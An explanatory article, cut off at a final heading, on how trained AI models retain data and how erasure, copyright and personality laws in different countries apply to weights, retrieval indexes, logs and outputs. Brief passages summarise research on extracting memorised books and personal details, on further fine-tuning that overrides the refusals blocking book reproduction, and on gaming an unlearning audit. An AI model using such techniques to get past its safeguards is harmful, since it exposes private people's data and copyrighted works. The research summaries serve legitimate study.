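# Conflicting national rules on what AI models must forget or may retain

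## What does a trained model keep, and which laws can tell it to forget?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train their models on very large collections of text, images and other material, much of it copied from the public internet. Those collections include facts about living people and works still under copyright. Countries differ on whether a person can have information removed from a finished model, whether the developer needed permission to train on someone's song or novel, and how far a politician or an actor can stop a model from describing or imitating them. Developers offer the same models in many countries, so one model can fall under several countries' rules.

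Much of the disagreement depends on the technical question of what remains of a document after a model has trained on it. In one invented case, Odile Marrenby ran a bakery in Lyon that went bankrupt in 2011, and a local newspaper and a court notice reported it. In another, the lyrics of "Lanterns on the Weir", a song still in copyright, appear on several hundred web pages. A developer copies the newspaper report, the court notice and the lyrics pages, and trains a model on them.

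### How a corpus becomes weights

The training corpus is the stored material a developer uses to train a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports datasets of "trillions of tokens" in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, converted into a number so that a computer can calculate with it.

A model is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the simplified example 2x + 5. The structure is to multiply x by one number and add another, and those two numbers are adjustable. Changing them from 2 and 5 to 4 and 7 gives a different result for the same x. A large language model has billions of these adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what it outputs.

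Training sets the model's weights, which start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. The training program feeds in a passage, such as the line in *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people". Given "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, "people", and shifts the weights very slightly to make that token more probable. It does the same for each later token in the passage, and then for the rest of the corpus. The developer could destroy the corpus afterwards, and the model would run exactly as before.

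The weights mostly pick up general patterns this way, such as grammar, style and which facts go with which names. But several hundred copies of "Lanterns on the Weir" all push the weights in the same direction, and the model may come to predict each next word of the chorus with near certainty. This is called memorisation, which *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines as the possibility of reconstructing from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data. Extraction means getting such a copy out by prompting or sampling. The paper's main example, taken from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, is GPT-4 continuing an article about taxi licences for several paragraphs with only a few words changed. The legal scholars Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig describe an experiment that extracted over 10,000 verbatim training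 examples from ChatGPT, including personal details such as phone numbers and home addresses.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, by contrast, says that models "do not store or retain copies" of training data and only adjust their parameters to reflect patterns. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a sufficiently detailed pattern can describe a text perfectly, so the memorised text is in the model. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the Copyright Office reasons similarly that if a model produces a passage that nobody put in the prompt, the passage must exist in some form in the weights. OpenAI's account is fair for a sentence that appeared once in training and that the model cannot repeat, but it is hard to reconcile with the taxi article. Courts have not uniformly settled the separate question of whether text in the weights is a "copy" in the legal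 sense.

### Why a fact has no single address

Suppose the model can answer a question about Marrenby's bankruptcy. A weight that helps to produce "bankrupt" after "Marrenby" also helps to produce unrelated words after other names, so nobody can open the weights and find an entry under her name.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer below. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) places factual recall mainly in components called multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. There the signals for "Michael" and "Jordan" combine, and fixed weights add the facts associated with that combination. The same weights can do this for several facts at once.

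In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg tested how widely a single fact is spread across a model's layers. They gave prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" to two open models, each with about eight billion weights. Then, layer by layer, they swapped in the numbers the model computes for a different person, to find out which layers it could do without and still answer "German". Typically the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For most of the facts they tested, at least one other set of layers could also produce the answer.

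*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to this picture in single neurons (the small units inside an MLP layer) that respond consistently to one well-known person or place. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a neuron damaged recall of that one entity in 131 of 200 cases. Reversing the neuron for Barack Obama lowered the recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 but barely changed the score for Donald Trump. Effects in the six other models were weaker.

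This finding is of limited help to someone like a retired baker, because all 200 entities were popular. The researchers also intervened while the model was running and did not change its weights, and a neuron that gives access to facts about Obama is not the only part of the model that holds them. CNIL, France's data protection regulator, takes a cautious view in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It calls each piece of data's contribution to a model "diffuse" and considers that a developer generally cannot identify everything a model has memorised about a person unless that person supplies additional information.

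### Five places where data can sit

A chatbot's answer can draw on more than the model's weights. *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a paper from the Bavarian data protection commissioner (BayLfD), lists training, the user's prompt, the operator's standing instructions, the chat history and, in some systems, documents from outside the model. For the legal questions, it helps to treat the training corpus, the weights, the retrieval index, the conversation logs and the output separately, because "forgetting" means something different for each.

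Information is, in principle, easy to remove from the training corpus. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can treat the corpus like a database and cut items before training starts. Forgetting Marrenby here means deleting the newspaper story and the court notice, and forgetting the song means deleting the lyric pages. Finding those pages can be laborious. CNIL notes that a very large scraped corpus is hard to search by keyword, and suggests that a developer could ask the person for the web addresses of the pages concerned. Deleting the pages also doesn't change a model that has already been trained on them.

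Forgetting in the weights means changing the numbers themselves so that the model no longer outputs the bankruptcy or the chorus. The developer can train a new model on the reduced corpus, but this is often prohibitively expensive. Machine unlearning aims to avoid that expense by changing the trained weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Even full retraining may not prevent a model from producing similar material. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him, because models generalise from the rest of their training data. Similarly, if the clean-up missed a music review that quotes the chorus, the new model could still reproduce part of "Lanterns on the Weir".

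Many systems also use retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to use when it answers a question. The conference of German data protection authorities (DSK) describes the usual design in its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). Software cuts documents into short passages, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores both in an index. When a question arrives, the software converts it too, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt. None of this changes the model's weights. If the operator deletes the court notice from the index, the system can no longer retrieve it from there. DSK describes this as easy compared with changing what a model has learned. But if Marrenby reads about her bankruptcy in an answer, she cannot easily tell whether it came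 from the weights or from a document. The index may also belong to a different company from the one that trained the model.

Conversation logs hold what users type and what the system replies. A former customer might type in the whole story of the bakery, or paste in the song. Chats do not change the weights as they happen, but deleting information from them is still harder than it looks. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, asked ChatGPT to forget a fact and saw it reappear in the next exchange. In Microsoft's Copilot, a fact remained in the chat history after it was removed from "Saved memories". In Google's Gemini, deleting the user's messages that mentioned Paris left replies that still allowed a reader to work out the city. OpenAI offers users a setting that controls whether it uses their chats to improve its models, and a chat used that way can end up in a later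 training corpus and then in later weights.

The output is the answer itself, and an output filter is software around the model that blocks or alters certain answers without changing the weights. With a filter in place, the system refuses a question about Marrenby and answers a request for the lyrics with a summary, but the model can still produce the lyrics and the information about Marrenby. If the filter works from a list of names, the operator must keep Marrenby's name on file to suppress it. CNIL prefers filters that apply general rules against outputting personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have complained.

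Output can also contain claims that appear nowhere else. If a model states that Marrenby went to prison for fraud, the statement may be a plausible run of words that didn't come from any document. In that case, deleting pages from the corpus would not help.

### Three bodies of law

Data protection law gives people control over information about themselves. Anyone the data identify can complain, even if the information is true. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets Marrenby ask for a copy of her data, have errors corrected, object to the data's use and, under Article 17, demand erasure in certain circumstances. The GDPR does not define erasure. According to Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* (2025), past decisions have accepted physical purging, anonymisation and delisting, which removes a page from the search results for a person's name but leaves it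 online. Whether these rights apply to a model's weights depends on whether the model is anonymous, meaning that nobody could identify a person from it by means they were reasonably likely to use. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) describes how European regulators have interpreted that test differently. The Hamburg and Danish authorities held that language models do not store personal data in their weights, while the European Data Protection Board declined to treat all models as anonymous.

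Copyright lets its holder control the copying of expression. It covers the words and melody of "Lanterns on the Weir" but not the story the song tells. The songwriter or publisher can complain, but Marrenby cannot, even if the song is about her. Unless a licence or a legal exception covers the use, a rightholder can seek money, an end to the copying and sometimes destruction of the copies. A claim can arise wherever copying occurs. The law firm Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* lists the places the Copyright Office identified: the dataset, the copies made in training (including weights that embody substantial protected expression), retrieval and the output.

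The law of reputation and personality limits what others may say or show of a person. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Personality rights, whose commercial side Americans call the right of publicity, protect a name, face or voice. Marrenby can complain if a chatbot calls her a fraudster. In some countries, the singer of "Lanterns on the Weir" can complain if a music generator clones her voice for a new song, though the songwriter may have no claim. Claimants usually seek a correction, an order to stop, and damages. These claims concern the model's output, since a false statement that never reaches an audience harms nobody's reputation.

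National exceptions aside, the reach of each body of law looks roughly like this:

| Place | Data protection | Copyright | Reputation and personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Access, correction, objection, erasure | Copies made to build the corpus | Seldom |
| Weights | Only if the model is not anonymous | Disputed; strongest for memorised works | Seldom, except as a way to prevent repetition |
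| Retrieval index | Same rights as for the corpus | Copies made for retrieval | Indirectly, as the source of an answer |
| Conversation logs | Rights of users and of people they mention | Seldom the target | Seldom |
| Output | Correction, objection, suppression | Answers that reproduce or closely resemble a work | The main target |

### Must delete, may keep, must keep

A law can require deletion, permit retention or require retention. Article 17 of the GDPR requires deletion when its conditions apply. The US rule on children's online privacy also requires deletion. Duffourc and colleagues explain that a service must delete a child's data once it no longer reasonably needs them for the purpose of collection. Regulators can go further and order a company to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, made a photo-storage company delete algorithms it had trained on users'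 biometric data without their explicit consent.

Other laws permit retention without requiring it. The general privacy statutes of California and Virginia exclude publicly available information, so a developer may keep much of it. Copyright exceptions similarly permit retention for the uses they cover. Even the GDPR sometimes allows it. In an example from CNIL, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that correctly describes their office. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would cost so much, but it may also agree.

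Duties to keep data are rarer and mostly concern records. CNIL notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training data, including where it came from. A developer can usually record that it used a newspaper's website without keeping the article about the bakery. Courts can also order a company to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, and such an order may cover the training data itself.

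Two countries' rules strictly contradict each other only if they impose opposite duties over the same data in the same place. If one country requires a company to delete information about Marrenby's bankruptcy and another only permits the company to keep it, the company can obey both by deleting it everywhere, but this withholds a fact that the second country would have let its residents read. An order to preserve conversation logs does not prevent a company from removing Marrenby from the weights, but it does conflict with a user's demand to delete those logs, unless one of the two laws makes an exception for the other.

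## Can a person or a work be removed from trained weights?

Once someone has found the court notice about Odile Marrenby, they can delete it from the corpus in minutes. Removing information about her bankruptcy from a model that has already trained on the notice is harder, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can do it reliably without training a new model. The difficulty depends partly on how much the model retained.

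### How much models memorise

Books give the clearest measurements, because researchers can compare a model's output with the original text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta, among others, used for training. The researchers drew half at random and chose the rest by hand, including famous titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

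For each book, a program gives the model 50 tokens and calculates the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The program then moves ten characters further into the book and repeats the calculation. Researchers call this probabilistic extraction. The program only has to multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the 50 correct tokens:

P(continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

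A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce a 50-token passage with a probability of only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of roughly 87% per token. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

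These probabilities are for a single attempt. Suppose a model, given the verse of "Lanterns on the Weir", has a 1% chance of continuing with the exact chorus. If it is given the same verse 100 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that it never produces the chorus is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that it does so at least once is about 63%. In 1,000 attempts, the chorus is almost certain to appear. A widely used chatbot could easily get that many requests for a popular song.

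For three of the models, the table shows the share of each of two books that the model would reproduce, passage by passage, with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
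| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books are like *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from across Books3, but the researchers got it to generate a nearly exact copy of all of *Harry Potter* from the first few words of chapter one. Each side in a copyright case can therefore cite an accurate result that supports its position.

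Even these figures are probably too low, because they count only exact matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts copies with a few small differences. One passage tested in that paper had no measurable chance of exact reproduction but an 86% chance of appearing within five edits of the original.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse such requests and put filters around them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models, all now old, in August and September 2025. Counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures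 can't be used to rank them, and most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. The low figure for GPT-4.1 doesn't show that the rest of the book is missing from its weights, since the model refused to continue after the first chapter.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) suggests that a model can retain text that it refuses to reproduce. After further training, three commercial-grade models reproduced up to 85–90% of certain copyrighted books, output that their safeguards normally block.

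Models can also leak personal details, as *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) confirmed in tests on Llama 3.2. The paper found large numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, a web corpus that many developers use.

### Training again without the data

Retraining on the reduced corpus is the surest way to remove a document, because a document the model never trained on cannot have shaped its weights. It is expensive because the developer throws away all the work that went into the old model. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer could handle many people's requests in one run, though Marrenby would then have to wait for the next one.

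The guarantee covers documents rather than facts, because other material in the corpus may hold the same information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because he appears in people's own photographs. Similarly, *FUNU* (2025) notes that removing one person's record from a dataset may barely change the model if similar people's records have the same effect on it.

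Retraining can even harm the people who stay in the data. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) proved that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls a very small number of records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by issuing deletion requests, even if the system retrains perfectly each time. The proof does not demonstrate an attack on a chatbot, but it counts against treating perfect retraining as the ideal for privacy.

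Sharding reduces the cost of retraining. The developer splits the corpus into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. If the court notice is in part seven, the developer retrains only the seventh model, at about a twentieth of the cost of full retraining, and the guarantee of removal is just as strong.

This works much better for Marrenby's two documents than for the song. If 300 lyric pages fall at random into 20 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.95^300, or about one in five million, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Sharding also has to be in place before training starts, so it cannot help with a model that already exists. And each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the text, which is a serious handicap because so much of a language model's ability comes from the size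 of its corpus. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that such schemes do not scale to training large language models.

### Changing the weights of an existing model

Gradient ascent, the simplest kind of machine unlearning, runs ordinary training in reverse: it shifts the weights so that the passages the model should forget become less probable. On its own this soon damages everything else, so developers usually keep training the model on other material at the same time. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the combined goal in roughly this form:

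total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The loss is a number that training is designed to reduce, and α sets how much the other material counts. In Marrenby's case, the forget loss falls as the model becomes less likely to write "bankrupt" after her name. Some versions instead train the model to reply "I don't know".

These methods need far less computing than retraining, but they come with no guarantee. The developer tests the result by asking the model questions and seeing whether it still answers them. Some unlearning methods come with a proof that the altered model resembles a retrained one, but most of these proofs cover much simpler models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, concludes that the fundamental limits of unlearning are largely unknown.

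Unlearning also damages other knowledge. In one experiment by Krishnan and colleagues, a model's performance on questions about people it was not meant to forget fell by 25%. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) tried to remove well-learned information about real people from a model, and found that some existing methods scored highly on forgetting but left the model almost useless. The paper's own method largely avoided this.

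Most unlearning methods also need a copy of the data that the model is supposed to forget, so the company has to keep the court notice until the unlearning is finished. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) proposes a method that works without that copy, using the remaining data and some information saved from training.

Direct editing is a more targeted method, in which the developer tries to find the weights that produce a fact and changes only those, so that "Marrenby" no longer leads to "bankrupt". This takes little computation if the developer finds the right weights. Layer-swapping experiments by Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit could fail because a second set of layers can often supply the same answer. An edit can also spoil other facts that depend on the same weights. Bogen and colleagues class editing as a way of suppressing output, and say it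 cannot guarantee that the model will never produce the material.

### Whether forgotten material comes back

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model after release, training it a little further for a particular job, and this can undo the unlearning. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) used gradient ascent to cut the score of the model Qwen3-8B on a test of hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%. Just 25 steps of further training on the same subject brought it back to 61.0%. The paper's own method resisted this better, but after 100 steps the score was still 58.4%, not far below the original.

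Harmless training can bring back forgotten material even when no one is trying to restore it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model on data that contains none of the forgotten answers can restore them. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports the same problem with its own method. After fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples, about 40% of attempts to elicit the forgotten material succeeded. The paper concludes that the method had suppressed the material rather than erased it.

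A deleted fact can return even when the deletion worked. *When Forgotten Facts Return* also studied models of knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. Even a model retrained without certain facts recovered them after further training, presumably because the remaining facts implied them. A fair test therefore compares the unlearned model with a retrained one after both have had the same further training.

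Song and colleagues made that comparison using TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, for which a clean model that never saw the authors is available. They examined 398 models, unlearned with eight methods, for traces of an author's name in the middle layers when the model did not output it. In 85% of the models, they found more traces than in the clean one. They then trained some of the models on a few of the forgotten authors and checked whether facts about the others returned. For two of the methods, the recovery rates were 80% and 69.5% where a separate test had rated the deletion as shallow, and 2.5% and zero where it had rated the deletion as deep.

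So approximate unlearning can last, at least for invented authors, and you can't infer much from the method's name about whether it did. But this audit would not give Marrenby a certificate. It predicted fairly well which models would regain knowledge, but its predictions of which facts would return were no better than guessing. It is also easy to game. Training a model to do well on the audit hid the knowledge without removing it. The trace score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, while recovery rose from 28.3% to 38.7%.

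*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compares 20 other tests on 150 models. But *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) points out that approximate methods often cannot control how completely they remove a given record. A regulator would probably find it easier to verify retraining, by inspecting the corpus and training records, than to verify a change to existing weights.

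Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often shrink a model before release by storing each weight less precisely, which engineers call quantization. Four bits allow only 16 different values. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34. Compression rounds both numbers to 0.3, and the change is gone. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes the relapse to this rounding and reports that eight-bit compression, with its 256 values, does much less harm. Unlearning by gradient ascent did survive four-bit compression, but only because it had changed the model so drastically that the model also lost much of its general ability.

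Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, change only the layers that matter most for forgetting, and report that much more of the forgetting survives compression. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit compression raised the score for verbatim recall of news articles only from 1.10 to 5.79, but raised the score for knowing what the articles said more, from 19.37 to 28.80. The knowledge score matters more for someone in Marrenby's position, since she objects to the fact and not to the newspaper's wording.

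### People whom many documents mention

Two documents in the corpus mention Marrenby, while a head of government might appear in millions. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether this difference affects unlearning. They trained four small models on 10,000 invented biographies, with some people appearing ten times as often as others, then made the models unlearn facts such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when given the start of a biography to complete, the same model scored about 20 percentage points higher on the people who appeared more often. Larger models retained more after unlearning than smaller ones.

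The same thing happened with real facts, such as capital cities and who wrote which books, in OLMo-7B, a model whose training corpus is public. After unlearning, it either kept answering questions about common facts or stopped answering them but still rated the correct answers as true. Rare facts were easier to remove.

TOFU and similar benchmarks may make unlearning look easier than it is, because they add invented facts to a model late in its training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that knowledge from the original training fades more slowly than knowledge from later fine-tuning. It also proved, under certain assumptions, that removing the older knowledge must also remove some of the model's other knowledge.

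Someone can also ask about a person without using a name, as in a question about the Lyon baker who went bankrupt in 2011. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested such a question after unlearning an invented author, and with several methods the model could still identify the author. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) argues that a developer needs to delete a person's individual details and also break the links between them. Its tests used synthetic profiles, and it warns that other routes to the person may remain.

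On this evidence, public figures are the hardest people to remove. Marrenby's obscurity makes her easier to remove, provided someone can find the few documents that mention her.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use the word "unlearning" for two aims. Removal means eliminating certain data's effect on the weights, while suppression means keeping certain content out of the answers. Either can succeed without the other, because a filter leaves the weights unchanged and a retrained model may still produce content that its developer deleted from the training data.

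Which aim matters depends on the complaint. If Marrenby objects that a company used her data without permission, retraining addresses that but a filter does not. If she objects to what her customers read, a filter may be enough, while retraining may not be. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance. They want judges and regulators to treat it as one kind of reasonable effort and accept imperfect results.

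Those who defend approximate unlearning mostly accept the distinction but dispute how pessimistic to be. They can point to the deep deletions in the audit by Song and colleagues, and to *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), whose method kept forgotten knowledge from resurfacing in three models after harmless further training. Deliberate attempts at recovery are a tougher test. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained its models on the forgotten material again, and reports that its method resists recovery better than the usual ones but not as well as full retraining.

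*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues instead that the law requires less than computer scientists assume. On this view, anonymisation satisfies the GDPR, so a developer need not remove every effect of the court notice as long as nobody can connect what remains with Marrenby. The paper's method builds that protection into the model before anyone asks for deletion.

This is a good argument against the view that retraining is the only lawful option. It does not help the songwriter, because removing the names from a lyric does not make it lawful to copy. For a model without such protection built in, the developer would still have to show that nobody could extract information about the bankruptcy by reasonable means, which is hard when a little further training may bring it back.

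## Does the EU right to erasure reach the weights?

Suppose Odile Marrenby asks the developer to erase everything about her bankruptcy. Under the GDPR, the developer has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. It must determine whether she has a ground for erasure and whether the weights hold any data about her. The GDPR is fairly clear about the grounds, but European authorities have openly disagreed since 2024 about whether weights hold personal data.

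### Grounds, exceptions and related rights

Article 17 lists six grounds for erasure, and Marrenby needs only one.

| Ground | Marrenby's position |
|---|---|
| The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for | Arguable for the stored corpus once training ends, unless the developer will train on it again |
| The person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis | Irrelevant, since nobody asked for her consent |
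| The person objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue | Probably her best ground |
| The company processed the data unlawfully | Depends on whether the developer had a legal basis for scraping and training |
| EU or national law requires erasure | Unlikely |
| An online service collected the data from a child | Irrelevant |

Developers that scrape the web can't ask everyone for consent, so they usually rely on legitimate interest, which lets a company use personal data for its own purposes unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a company using this legal basis for AI must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, and no less intrusive way of pursuing it. The company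 must then weigh that interest against people's rights, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. The 2011 newspaper story was public, but Marrenby could hardly have expected anyone to train a language model on it.

A company that relies on legitimate interest must also respect the right to object in Article 21. Marrenby would give reasons from her own situation, such as suppliers refusing her credit because of the old story. The developer must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. If it can't, she can demand erasure.

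Article 17 also lets a company keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, or legal claims. Another exception covers archiving, research and statistics, if erasure would seriously impair them. A developer would probably rely on freedom of information. That argument is weak for data about a bakery that failed 15 years ago, but much stronger for data about a finance minister's bankruptcy. Courts have mostly worked out this distinction in cases about search engines.

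If the chatbot claims that Marrenby went to prison for fraud, she would use Article 16, which lets people have inaccurate data corrected. Article 19 then requires the company to report the correction or erasure to everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

All these rights apply only to personal data. If the weights contain none, Marrenby can have the newspaper story deleted from the corpus but has no claim over the model trained on it.

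### Hamburg's answer

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took that position in a July 2024 discussion paper. *Do large language models store personal data?* (poklaszlo, 2024) reproduces its first thesis, that storing a language model is not "processing" under the GDPR because the model stores no personal data. The reasoning starts with how models split text into tokens. "Marrenby" might become "Mar", "ren" and "by", none of which identifies anyone. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), the commissioner concluded that what remains after training "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals".

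Two consequences follow, and MoFo's *Do LLMs Store Personal Data* (2024) attributes them to both the Danish and Hamburg authorities. People have no rights over the model itself, and a company may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the GDPR in training it. But people keep their rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, so Marrenby could still require the operator to stop its chatbot from telling customers about the bankruptcy.

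This has practical advantages. The duty falls on the part of the system that causes the harm, an operator can meet it with an output filter, and no authority has to check whether an unlearning method worked. These advantages matter because unlearning is unreliable.

The argument that individual tokens identify no one is much weaker, because what matters is whether anyone can extract the information. A compressed customer list still contains personal data, even though no single byte of the file identifies anyone. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even when its technical encoding hides the connection, because software may be able to recover it.

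### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The EDPB adopted its opinion in December 2024, after the Irish authority asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Irish authority noted that national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered that such a model is not always anonymous, and that authorities must assess each one. It said that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. Some models can never be anonymous because they exist to provide personal data, and the EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate that voice.

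For other models, the test has two parts, and a model has to pass both:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both parts must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on their cost, the time they take, the available technology and any other information a person might have. An authority may therefore reach different conclusions about a model that only a company's employees can use and one that anyone can download.

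Read literally, this test is very demanding. VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, points out that ChatGPT and Copilot can name the head of Switzerland's data protection authority. A model that can do so from its weights, because it trained on pages about him, fails the second part of the test. Most general-purpose chatbots can name many officials, so few of their models could count as anonymous.

But Marrenby may still have nothing to erase. The test determines whether the GDPR applies to the model, while her claim also requires the model to contain data about her. A model may contain personal data about thousands of politicians but none about a baker in Lyon.

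### What the developer has to show

A developer that calls its model anonymous has to support the claim with evidence. The EDPB suggests that authorities look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed or disguised personal data before training, and whether it used methods that limit memorisation. Differential privacy, for example, adds calculated random noise during training so that no single record can affect the weights much. Output filters also count, but mainly towards the second part of the test, because they don't stop someone with direct access to the weights from extracting data.

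The developer should then test the model against known attacks, including attempts to make it repeat its training data and attempts to work out whether a particular record was in the corpus. The EDPB warns that passing such a test is evidence only that the model resists that attack. This matters because extraction methods keep improving.

The EDPB also wants documentation of who ran the tests, how, and with what results. It suggests including the ratio of training data to parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens has 200 training tokens per parameter, so it cannot have kept everything. But that average is little help in judging whether the model has kept a particular person's data. For example, the Llama model that memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* retained very little of most other books.

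If the authority can't confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer breached its GDPR duty of accountability. The developer therefore bears the risk of uncertainty, whereas under Hamburg's thesis it would not have had to show that its measures were effective.

### How both positions fare against extraction

The experiment that extracted phone numbers and home addresses from ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models store no personal data. A defender of Hamburg's position could reply that the personal data came into being only when the chatbot answered, but that doesn't explain how the model got the digits right.

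VISCHER takes a position between the two. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt. On this view, the same weights could be personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only sorts invoices.

Intermediate cases are hard to judge. Suppose a model mentions Marrenby's bankruptcy in one out of 10,000 answers about her. Someone who asks once will almost certainly not see it. But as with the chorus of "Lanterns on the Weir", enough attempts make it likely to appear, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can automate them. The EDPB expressly includes "probabilistic" extraction but gives no figure for an "insignificant" likelihood.

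The developer has a good argument that a rare answer among many guesses reveals little. If other answers say that Marrenby retired, emigrated or won a prize, a reader cannot tell which one came from the court notice. The EDPB partly counters this argument by treating inaccurate, statistically inferred statements as possible personal data too.

The EDPB's case-by-case approach fits the evidence better than a blanket rule that models do or don't contain personal data, because models keep some people's details and not others'. But it means a developer can't know in advance whether an authority will accept its model as anonymous.

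### Identifiable to whom?

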